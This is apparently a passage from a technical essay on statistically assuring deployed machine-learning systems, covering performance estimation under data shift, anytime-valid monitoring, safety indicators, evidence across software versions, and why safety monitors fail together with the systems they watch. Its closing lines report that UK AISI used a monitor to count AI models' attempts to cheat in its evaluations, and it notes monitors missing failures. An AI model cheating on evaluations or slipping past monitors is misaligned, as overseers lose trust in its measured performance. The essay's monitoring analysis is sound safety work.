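*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that calibrates each class separately. This matters when one class is rare, such as stop signs in road images, because a single correction mostly fits the common class. The tool mainly targets changes in how images are taken, such as a new hospital scanner. Across 197 such changes in three classification tasks, separate calibration reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points, and the best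 variant reached 2.9. The error in estimated sensitivity, the share of a class that the model finds, fell from 20 to 15 points.

An error of 15 points is 75 times the stop-sign target of 0.2%. Better calibration could close this gap only if it were extremely precise. If 500,000 signs are spread among 250 million images, a recogniser that just meets the target misses 1,000 of them. An average calibration error of only 0.00001 on the remaining images would add about 2,500 nonexistent misses to the estimate. MOVAL can help a hospital notice that a model performs badly on a new scanner, but it cannot support a claim about failures this rare.

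### When the right answers change

No method can detect from inputs alone that the right answers have changed. Suppose the German authorities change the meaning of a sign from "give way" to "stop". The cars record the same images as before, and the recogniser gives the same answers with the same confidence, but it now misses a stop sign at every one of these signs.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves the general result that accuracy can't be estimated from unlabelled data without assumptions about what kind of change occurred, and that no single method works for all kinds. More unlabelled data don't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) states, for a related problem, that the missing information has to come from a labelled audit of cases from the new setting.

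Unlabelled data can still support such an audit. Prediction-powered inference averages a model's predictions over a large unlabelled set, then corrects that average by the predictions' average error on a small labelled sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this method to detection and false-alarm rates under covariate shift. Suppose a model predicts a miss rate of 0.0015 over a million signs. People check 5,000 of them and find 15 misses, where the model predicted 7.5. The predicted rate was too low by 7.5 / 5,000 = 0.0015, so the corrected estimate is 0.0030.

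The standard error is still about 0.0008, nearly the same as for the 5,000 checked signs alone, unless the model is good at predicting which signs the recogniser misses. When failures are rare, most of the estimate's precision therefore comes from the labelled sample. A developer who suspects that the right answers have changed in one condition can check a random sample of signs from that condition. If the recogniser reads 1,497 of them without a miss, the result supports the target for that condition at 95% confidence, without any assumption about how the old and new data are related.

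## Rechecking the claim during operation and after updates

The bounds in the previous sections hold for one planned analysis of the data. But a fleet in service sends new data every week, and its developer keeps changing the software, so the claim has to allow for repeated checks and new versions.

### Why weekly checks weaken a bound

Suppose people check the recogniser's output for 1,500 signs a week. Each week the developer recalculates the 95% upper bound from all the data so far, and announces success as soon as the bound is at most 0.002. As with a test that is extended after a miss, each check gives the recogniser another chance to pass. It passes if it has no misses among 1,500 signs in the first week, at most one among 3,000 by the second, three among 4,500 by the third or six among 6,000 by the fourth. If its true miss rate is just above 0.002, its chance of having passed rises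 from 5% in the first week to about 9% by the fourth.

The chance of a false positive grows with further checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that stopping at the first significant result leads to a false-positive rate of 100% if the experiment can run forever. Readers can't see the problem in the published numbers, because six misses among 6,000 signs look the same whether the developer checked once or four times. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that readers need to know the protocol for collecting the data.

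A developer who plans 52 weekly checks could divide the 5% error allowance among them. Each check would then need 99.9% confidence, which takes about 3,470 signs without a miss instead of 1,497. This method is valid, but the developer has to fix the number of checks in advance.

### Betting against the claim

An evidence process, or e-process, lets the developer check the claim any number of times. It works like a gambler who starts with one euro and repeatedly bets against the hypothesis that the miss rate is within the target. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above one euro. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α euros is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the developer rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20 euros.

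For the stop-sign recogniser, the developer could bet that the miss rate is 0.006. After each sign, the developer multiplies the wealth by the probability of the observed result if the miss rate is 0.006, divided by its probability if the rate is 0.002. A miss triples the wealth, and a correct reading multiplies it by 0.994/0.998, or about 0.996. If the true rate is 0.002, the average factor is exactly 1, and at lower rates it is below 1.

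The table covers five weeks in which people check 500 signs a week. The last column gives the ordinary p-value, which is the probability of at least this many misses in total if the rate is 0.002.

| Week | Misses | Factor for the week | Product so far | p-value for a single look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.67 | 1.48 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.22 | 6.63 | 0.02 |
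| 5 | 3 | 3.67 | 24.3 | 0.005 |

The evidence process raises the alarm in week 5, after 12 misses where the target allows five on average. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would have raised it in week 3, but would also cause far more false alarms over the years. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compares the two approaches in simulated surveys with no real effect, checking the results after every ten respondents. The conventional test produced too many false positives, while the evidence process kept the false positive rate below 5%.

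The developer can also support the claim itself by betting against the hypothesis that the rate is above 0.002. If they bet on a rate of 0.0005, the wealth reaches 20 after 1,995 signs without a miss, and each miss adds about 920 signs to the number needed. Betting on a rate of zero would take only 1,497 signs without a miss, as in the classical test, but the first miss would permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

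A long good period makes the alarm slow to detect a later decline. If the recogniser missed signs at half the target rate, the wealth would typically be below 10⁻¹²⁶ after 100,000 signs. If the recogniser then suddenly got worse, it would take a great many misses to bring the wealth back up. The developer can avoid this by restarting the process every quarter, but the threshold then has to rise from 20 to 80 to keep the yearly false-alarm probability at 5%.

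### A monitor for learned safety certificates

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to barrier certificates, a kind of safety proof. A barrier certificate assigns a nonnegative number B to every state of a system, with B at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected value of B never increases from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's starting value. But when developers learn the certificate from data, this condition may fail in some states, or stop holding when the environment changes.

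The monitor tracks the wealth from a series of bets against the condition. At each step it multiplies this wealth by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier steps. Cao and colleagues simulated episodes of 400 steps with α at 5%. For two systems with valid certificates, the alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state. For two with invalid certificates, it exceeded 5% from about four in five starting states and peaked at 92% for one system and 96% for the other.

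They also tested a robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. In 180 runs with deliberate faults, such as rotated commands, the arm left its permitted workspace 83 times (46.11%). With an alarm that stopped the arm, it left 19 times (10.56%). Some exits took only 35 to 39 steps, too few for enough evidence to accumulate.

This result depends on a threshold that starts low and rises during the run. The low start makes it easier to trigger an alarm early, but it increases the guaranteed limit on false alarms from the nominal 10% to about 27% per run. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 22% of runs. Stopping the arm also doesn't complete its task, and the success rate fell slightly, from 6.67% to 5.56%.

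An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but it does not necessarily predict harm. In one simulated system, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although no run left the safe region. The limit on false alarms also applies to each episode separately, so a 5% limit permits an average of 50 false alarms over 1,000 episodes even if the certificate is valid. Keeping the probability of any false alarm across all 1,000 episodes at 5% would require an alarm threshold of 20,000, which would delay detection.

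### When the data shift

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes a test that ignores harmless changes in the data. The test raises an alarm only if a lower bound on the average error rate since release exceeds an upper bound on the error rate before release by more than a tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times, even as the data change.

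The test needs true labels (correct answers) for cases from operation, and these are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses prediction-powered inference, with one true label per step and 15 labels from another model. In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 using true labels alone. For a language model that answered questions, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using true labels alone. The gain is modest, and most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Allowing a smaller chance would delay the alarms further.

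Averaging since release can also hide a later rise in the failure rate. If the recogniser misses 0.001 of its first million signs and 0.005 after that, its average exceeds 0.002 only after about 333,000 more signs.

Evidence processes also rely on assumptions, which can fail badly. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used such a process to detect changes in the errors of forecasting models, assuming that the errors were exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. On artificial data with this property, at most one of 60 runs raised an alarm. On real data that nobody had tampered with, all 135 runs did, where the 5% limit would allow about seven. The automatic response to the alarms sometimes made the forecasts much worse.

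The stop-sign process has a similar weakness. It assumes that the probability of a miss is at most 0.002 for each sign, whatever happened before it, but an hour of fog may make the probability much higher. A foggy week could then trigger an alarm even though the yearly average is within the target. Before relying on the process, the developer should replay recorded drives from a period when the claim held, in their original order, and count the alarms.

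The grader can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines language-model evaluations in which the system or the AI judge may have drifted. In two data sets, a common test that compares recent results with earlier ones raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of streams without drift, while an evidence process kept false alarms within its limit.

### Safety performance indicators

An alarm is more useful if the developer knows which part of the safety case it affects. Safety performance indicators provide this link, for example in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, give each indicator an exposure as well as a threshold, as in "at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations".

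Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as collisions at stop signs. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, can warn earlier. Laxman and colleagues recommend attaching indicators to detailed sub-claims, where they can reveal a problem before a safety-critical event occurs.

A dynamic safety case is one that the developer revises as such data arrive. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, propose an early version for hardware. They use a fault tree to calculate the highest failure rate each important component could have while the whole system still meets its target. If the observed rate exceeds this limit, engineers revisit the linked parts of the fault tree and the safety case. The method identifies the affected claims, but engineers still have to work out how much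 the risk has changed.

### Revising a risk model

Denney and Pai calculate that change for an aircraft that taxis autonomously. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and the main danger is running off the side of the runway. Their risk model contains initiating events, such as obscured runway markings, and barriers that should keep the aircraft on the runway. One barrier disengages the neural network when its estimates go wrong.

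In 32 flight tests this barrier worked 24 times, which gives a Beta(24, 8) prior with a mean of 0.75. Denney and Pai then suppose that the operator keeps the network engaged for longer to get more aircraft through, and that the barrier fails in four of the next ten operations. This gives a Beta(30, 12) posterior with a mean of 0.714. They also raise the probability of obscured markings from 0.05 to 0.067. With both changes, the probability of an overrun rises from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ per operation, a risk ratio of 1.49.

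If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability reaches about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 15 times the original value and above the approved level. The model can show this increase even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call such a gradual loss of safety margins practical drift.

The example's two updates are inconsistent, however. The barrier acts only when the markings are obscured, so six successes and four failures imply ten obscured markings, but the calculation adds only four. If there were only four, the barrier failed every time. Counting consistently gives a risk ratio of roughly 2.1 with ten obscured markings and 1.7 with four.

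Ten operations is also a very small sample. A barrier that works 75% of the time has a 22% chance of failing in at least four of them. The indicator in the example allows at most two failures in ten, and the same barrier would exceed that limit 47% of the time. Denney and Pai's software passes only the averages through the model, so the final ratio has no margin of error, though they plan to add one.

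### Penalising violations at once

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) want a single violation to have a visible effect. They describe each claim by its belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2).

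The worked example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. These counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The method then adds further uncertainty because the test data may be flawed. In operation, a frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten frames, the method adds the new successes and failures to the old ones. If there were violations, it also moves some of the belief to disbelief.

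This last step is deliberately not Bayesian. Suppose one frame in ten is a violation, which gives a disbelief of 1/12 for that window. Adding the counts alone would leave belief in the claim at about 0.956. If the penalty moves a twelfth of the belief, it falls to 0.876, as if about 195 successes had turned into failures. (This leaves out the added uncertainty.)

In the simulation, belief dropped when the network missed several cones, probably because other objects hid them, and then recovered slowly. Belief rose in a drive without violations, and much of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive. The simulator supplied the true positions of the cones, which a real car would not have.

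Without penalties and with a single kind of count, the numbers define a beta posterior for a success rate, given a uniform prior. After a penalty, the method can still draw a beta curve, but the curve is no longer a posterior. The output is therefore neither the probability that the claim is true nor the probability that the network will detect the next cone.

The method also mixes units, since the test counts cones and the indicator counts frames. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so belief in the claim would keep rising even though recall had fallen to 60%. Engineers can use the score to decide when to review a claim if they choose the threshold well. The developer should use the original counts to bound the failure rate.

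### Carrying the record over to a new version

A new version of a model is statistically a new system, and IEC 61508 accepts operating experience as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) finds this too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

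Their method uses the old version's record as evidence for the new one, based on a stated belief that, with probability φ, the new version fails no more often than the old one. The belief might rest on how often similar bug fixes have made things worse, or on the design, for example if the developer has only added an independent safety monitor. The same mathematics applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, or when a system is stress-tested in conditions that should be harder than those in use.

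In one example, the claim is at most one death per 100 million miles. The assessor is 90% confident that each version meets a goal a hundred times stricter, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table applies the formula before the new version has driven any miles.

| Miles without a death by the old version | Worst-case confidence in the new version |
|---|---|
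| 0 | 90% |
| 100 million | 92% |
| 460 million | 94% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 100 billion | 0.08% |

Confidence eventually collapses because the belief leaves too much open. The remaining 5% of doubt could lie entirely in the case where the old version is excellent and the new one just misses the target. This case becomes more probable as the old version's record improves.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the problem by requiring a stronger belief, that the new version is no worse with probability φ whatever the old version's true failure rate is. If the new version has handled N demands without failing, then as the old version's failure-free record grows, the worst-case confidence approaches but never exceeds the value that conservative Bayesian inference gives for a single system, with φ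 in place of the prior belief θ.

### When the belief is only 90% certain

Before the new version has handled any demands (N = 0), this value is φ. An assessor who is 90% certain that the update did no harm can therefore guarantee only 90% confidence in the new version at that point, however long the old version ran without failure. The next table uses the stop-sign target of 0.002 and a stricter target of 0.0002.

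| Belief φ | Confidence before any new operation | New clean signs needed for 95% | New clean signs needed for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 415 | 3,892 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0 | 2,562 |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 0 | 1,279 |

Both papers assume that the old version never failed, which is unrealistic for a recogniser that misses signs. But the stronger belief gives a simple bound even when the old version's record includes misses. If the old version meets its target with probability 99.98%, the new one does so with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9998, or just under 90%.

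Frequent updates make the problem worse. If a developer releases twelve updates a year and is independently 90% certain that each did no harm, the probability that none did harm is 28%. At 99% certainty, it is 89%. Evidence from each version's own operation can restore some confidence, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave combining evidence across several changes to future work.

They also note that if φ is at least as high as the confidence a regulator requires, the old record could in theory make new operational testing unnecessary. The claim would then depend entirely on φ, which is hard to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of a developer's updates do no harm would take 29 comparable harmless updates in a row. Showing the same for at least 99% of updates would take 299.

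The stronger belief is also hard to justify for a retrained recogniser. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues have in mind changes such as an added safety channel, where analysis can show that the new system is safer unless the analysis contains an error. Retraining may correct errors on snow-covered signs but introduce errors on signs that the old version read correctly. The developer can look for new errors by running both versions on the same labelled images. This also gives the new version its own test bound without new labelling, if the developer hasn't used those images to train or select it.

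## Whether the monitor fails together with the system

A retrained recogniser needs a new test bound. It may also need a new detection rate for the monitor, which may be worse at catching the misses that remain. Multiplying the recogniser's failure probability by the monitor's gives the probability that both fail only if the two fail independently. They may not, because fog that makes the recogniser miss a sign may well make the monitor fail too.

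### Why the two probabilities cannot be multiplied

Suppose 90% of signs are easy and 10% are hard. The table gives the probability that the recogniser misses a sign of each kind, and the probability that the monitor fails to flag such a miss.

| Signs | Share | Recogniser misses | Monitor stays silent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
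| Average | | 0.0059 | 0.125 | 0.0040 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0007 undetected misses per sign, about a third of the 0.002 target. The true rate is 0.0040, twice the target. Almost all of the undetected misses occur on the hard signs, where both the recogniser and the monitor do badly.

To find the missing term, let a be the recogniser's failure probability on a given sign and b the monitor's. Write each as its average plus a deviation that depends on the sign. When we multiply the two and average over all signs, the terms with only one deviation vanish, because deviations average to zero. This leaves

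average of a · b = (average of a) · (average of b) + Cov(a, b)

where the covariance, Cov(a, b), is the average product of the two deviations. With two kinds of sign, it is the product of their shares and of the differences between them:

0.9 × 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.001) × (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.0033

Adding this to 0.0007 gives 0.0040. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the same formula for any two pieces of software that back each other up. The formula helps explain why separately developed programs did not fail independently in earlier experiments.

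The covariance can also be negative. Suppose another monitor stays silent on 0.133 of misses on easy signs and 0.05 of misses on hard signs. Its average is still about 0.125, but the rate of undetected misses falls to 0.0004, which is half the figure that multiplication gives and less than a tenth of the rate with the first monitor. The monitor's average performance therefore matters much less than its performance on the signs that the recogniser misses.

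Calculating the product separately for easy and hard signs removes only part of the error, because signs also differ within each group. If the recogniser makes all its misses on one half of the hard signs, and the monitor is always silent there, the averages for hard signs can stay at 0.05 and 0.8 while the overall rate rises from 0.0040 to 0.0050.

### Measuring the monitor on actual failures

A developer can avoid the independence assumption by measuring the monitor only on signs that the recogniser really missed. The equation

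undetected misses per sign = misses per sign × share of misses that the monitor doesn't flag

is true however strongly the two are related. In the example, the monitor flags 31% of actual misses, and 0.0059 × 0.69 gives the correct 0.0040. The detection rate in the test-based bound is of this kind.

Testing the monitor on artificial failures can reintroduce the assumption. Suppose the developer picks signs at random, changes the recogniser's answer to "no sign" and counts how often the monitor objects. Most of the chosen signs are easy, so the monitor flags 87.5% of the planted misses. The developer then calculates 0.0059 × 0.125 and gets the same wrong figure, 0.0007. Planted misses can show that a monitor works at all, but they give its detection rate only if they resemble real misses.

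Real misses from a test must also resemble those in use. If only 1% of the test signs are hard, the monitor flags 70% of the misses in the test. A developer who corrects the recogniser's miss rate for the true mix of signs, but keeps this detection rate, calculates the rate of unflagged misses as 0.0059 × 0.30, or 0.0018. This seems to meet the target, but the true rate is still 0.0040. Any reweighting of the test results must therefore include the detection rate.

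### Improving the system can weaken the monitor

The detection rate can change even if the signs and the monitor stay the same. If an update eliminated every miss on easy signs, the recogniser's miss rate would fall by 15%, from 0.0059 to 0.0050. But the monitor would now flag only 20% of misses, so the rate of undetected misses would fall by only about 1%.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, explain why a checker's detection rate can depend on the program it checks. The checker examines a program's inputs together with its outputs, so two programs that receive the same inputs can give it different cases. One of their examples is a program that calculates sines, with a checker that raises an alarm if the result is above 1 or noticeably larger than the input. The checker catches every failure of a faulty version that returns 1.2 whenever it fails,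 but it catches no failures of a version that returns 0.5 where the answer should be 0.997.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this could make an improved vehicle less safe. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. A separate safety monitor, which used no machine learning, detected obstacles from laser measurements of the surroundings and triggered emergency braking. The network used a different sensor.

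Each version drove 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. Each trip first ran without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same actions with the monitor, but let it brake only during the last two seconds before a crash. This showed which of the network's crashes the monitor could prevent, without letting earlier false alarms change the trip. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

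| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 31% less often on average than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 13% more often. Further training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. With twice as many vehicles, the car would have become safer overall if the monitor had still prevented at least 66% of crashes, but it prevented only 60%.

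A developer who measured the monitor with the second version and reused the result for the fifth would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would be 39% too low.

Some of the differences, such as the 4% increase in normal traffic, may be due to chance, because there were at most 600 crashes per version and traffic level. But the drop in the share of crashes prevented is much too large to be due to chance, and the crash rate with the monitor rose at all four traffic levels. The fifth version was still safer than the first, which had 0.23 to 0.28 crashes per kilometre with the monitor.

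These cars crashed every few kilometres, so the numbers don't carry over to real vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers as proof that the effect can occur, and don't estimate how common it is. They conclude that developers need to assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. For the stop-sign recogniser, this means running the existing monitor on the new version's misses. Developers can't reuse the old detection rate just by arguing that the update did no harm to the recogniser.

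### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby describe one case in which multiplication is justified. The case grew out of the safety assessment of the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to claim that it has no design faults.

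Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Both systems can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby also assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

probability that both fail ≤ p_A · p_B

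The multiplication is valid because the demand affects whether A fails but not whether B contains a fault. If we know p_A and p_B, learning that B is faulty therefore doesn't change the probability that A will fail this time. Learning that B has failed does change it, because B's failure suggests that the demand was difficult, and A is more likely to fail on a difficult demand.

In practice, assessors don't know the two probabilities, and their doubts about them may be related. Engineers may have misunderstood what the reactor needs, for example, and built the same mistake into both systems. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such shared problems and assume that both systems then fail on every demand. This gives

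probability that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) · p_A · p_B

where p_A and p_B are now the assessors' average estimates, assuming no shared problem. With their example values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ only halves it, because C remains.

Suppose the stop-sign recogniser had a backup that could conceivably be perfect, and engineers gave it a 1% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying this by the recogniser's miss rate of 0.0059 gives 0.00006, far below the target, but that figure is an average over two very different possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the backup is perfect and prevents every undetected miss, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect and prevents none, which would leave the rate at 0.0059. The argument therefore supports only a 99% probability that the recogniser meets its target, well short of the 99.99%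 the developer wants.

### Why learned monitors seldom qualify

A single missed failure shows that a monitor is imperfect. The stop-sign monitor failed to flag 115 of 200 misses in the test, so p_B is 1 and the formula gives the monitor no credit. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any machine-learning model for a real-world task could be considered possibly perfect, because failures in such models are too easy to find. The developer of a learned monitor therefore has to rely on a measured detection rate.

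A monitor built from simple conventional software is less likely to fail together with the system, especially if engineers can prove that it meets its specification. But the specification may itself be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft was specified to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and actually rolled that fast, the monitor followed its specification and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

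A measurable quantity such as roll rate indicates a fault more reliably in some cases than in others. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat its accuracy as a question of reliability, to which the argument about perfection doesn't apply. The same is true of the car's position check. Engineers might prove that it correctly compares coordinates with the German border, but not that the satellite receiver always supplies the right coordinates.

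Where the argument does apply, Littlewood and Rushby extend it to a monitor of a continuously operating system. The rate of undetected failures is at most the system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures caused by parts that the system and monitor share. Even a 10⁻³ probability of imperfection would reduce the first term to a thousandth of the system's failure rate, and a shared sensor could then account for most of the remaining risk.

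### How much an unreliable monitor matters

Peter Popov and researchers at Intel Labs have modelled what happens when a car's safety monitors fail (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022, *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*). In their model, a car alternates between normal driving and hazards, such as getting too close to the vehicle ahead. Its perception system may recognise a hazard at once, late or not at all. The safety monitors are supposed to prevent an accident once the car has recognised the hazard.

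The frequency and length of hazards in the model come from recordings of German motorways. On average, a hazard occurred after every 18 seconds of normal driving. The researchers assumed the failure probabilities and varied them to see which mattered most. The next table gives the probability of at least one accident in 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving.

| Assumed failure | Probability of an accident |
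|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 in 10,000 hazards | almost 2% |
| Perception overlooks 5 in 10,000 hazards | 8% |
| Monitors fail at 1 in a million recognised hazards | over 80% |
| Monitors fail at 2 in a million recognised hazards | almost 100% |

A rough calculation explains the large difference. The car meets about 160 hazards an hour, or nearly 1.5 million in 9,100 hours. If the monitors fail on one hazard in a million and every such failure causes an accident, the car has about 1.5 accidents on average in that time. Overlooked hazards are a hundred times as common as these monitor failures, but under the model's assumptions only about one in 10,000 of them leads to an accident, so they cause roughly one accident per 100 million hazards.

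The ranking therefore depends on an assumption that the researchers could not check against data. If one in 100 overlooked hazards led to an accident, perception failures at the lowest rate in the table would be as dangerous as monitor failures at one in a million.

The model is still useful for setting a target. The paper's limit for the whole car is one severe accident in 100,000 hours. At 160 hazards an hour, the monitors could fail on at most one in 16 million recognised hazards, even if nothing else caused an accident. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 48 million hazards without a failure. That would require about 300,000 hours of driving on the road, the same as a direct test of the car's accident rate. Testing the monitors separately saves time only if the developer can produce realistic hazards faster than they occur in traffic.

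*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a later model that distinguishes intersections from open road and fast from slow driving. When perception missed one in 1,000 hazards and everything else worked, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was 0.001. When perception was perfect but the driving decisions and monitors failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability was 0.012. The paper describes this difference as two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 12. The model also uses one failure rate for the driving decisions and monitors together, so the result does not separate the effect of the monitors from that of the driving decisions.

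The 2025 results look much better than those from 2022, even though the assumed failure figure is ten times higher, probably because the two figures use different units. The 2022 figure is a probability per hazard, while the 2025 figure appears to be a rate per hour spent in hazardous situations, since a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hazard would make an accident almost certain within 9,100 hours.

The 2025 model also includes dependence between perception and the monitors. In one experiment, the driving decisions and monitors were a thousand times more likely to fail if perception had recognised the hazard late. This had almost no effect on safety, because perception initially overlooked only one in 100,000 hazards, so late recognition added just 1% to the failure rate of the driving decisions and monitors. But the 2022 paper cites detection accuracies of 80% to 99% per object for good perception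 systems. If perception initially overlooked one hazard in 100, the same dependence would make the failure rate about 11 times as high. Dependence can therefore be ignored only if perception very rarely overlooks a hazard at first.

### Unusual inputs and actual failures

Developers often test novelty detectors on images from outside the training data, but a good score there doesn't mean that they detect most failures. Suppose unfamiliar images cause a fifth of the recogniser's misses, and a monitor flags 95% of those but only 2% of misses on familiar-looking images. It then detects

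0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.206

or about 21% of all misses. If an update halves the misses on unfamiliar images and leaves the rest unchanged, the detection rate falls to about 12%, although the monitor is as good at recognising unfamiliar images as before.

A monitor that relies on the network's internal representation can also miss the same differences the network misses. For example, the detector of Li and colleagues could hardly distinguish dogs from the training classes. Missing the same differences directly causes positive covariance between the monitor's failures and the network's.

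Tests on actual failures give more relevant figures, but those figures also vary with the task, as they did for the computer-use monitor in *CURA*, and with the version of the system, as they did in the driving simulation. A developer should therefore report the detection rate for each important kind of failure and the number of failures used to calculate it.

### How much diversity helps

Engineers try to make joint failures less likely by giving the monitor different training data, sensors or methods from the system it watches. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this diversity can improve reliability, but that there is very little evidence of how much it helps, even on average. As of 2012, Airbus's flight-control computers had flown for many years, apparently without a critical failure where their design used diverse software. That record is encouraging, but it does not give a detection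 rate for any other system.

The monitor in the driving simulation used a different sensor and method from the controller, but it still became less effective as the controller improved. Such differences therefore don't guarantee a stable detection rate. The study had no comparison monitor that used the controller's sensor or machine learning, so it can't show how much the differences helped.

Diversity also fails if the two systems depend on a shared part. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and one of them was still judged healthy even though its commands no longer reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among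 the tanks instead, which could have revealed the problem much earlier. This would probably have helped more than adding another fuel gauge.

For the stop-sign recogniser, the developer can start with the misses that the present monitor doesn't flag. If snow causes most of them, a second neural network that uses the same camera may add little. A map is unaffected by snow, but it may lack new signs. The developer can compare the options by running each on the same confirmed misses and counting those that remain undetected. Two monitors that each flag 40% of misses would together flag 64% if their detections were statistically independent. The true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if they flag the same misses, to 80%, if they flag entirely different ones.

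## Whether the operating record is complete

Comparing monitors on confirmed misses works only if those misses are in the record. A failure missing from the record lowers the estimated failure rate just as a real improvement would, so the developer has to find out how much the record omits.

### How failures go missing

Some failures are missing from the record because people check only the cases that the monitor flags. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes how a diagnostic test can influence which patients get a definitive examination, such as a biopsy. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, the test is positive for 60 of them, and only patients with a positive test get a biopsy. The hospital then records only those 60 cases, so the test's detection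 rate appears to be 100% instead of 60%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a monitor to count attempts by AI models to cheat in its evaluations. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

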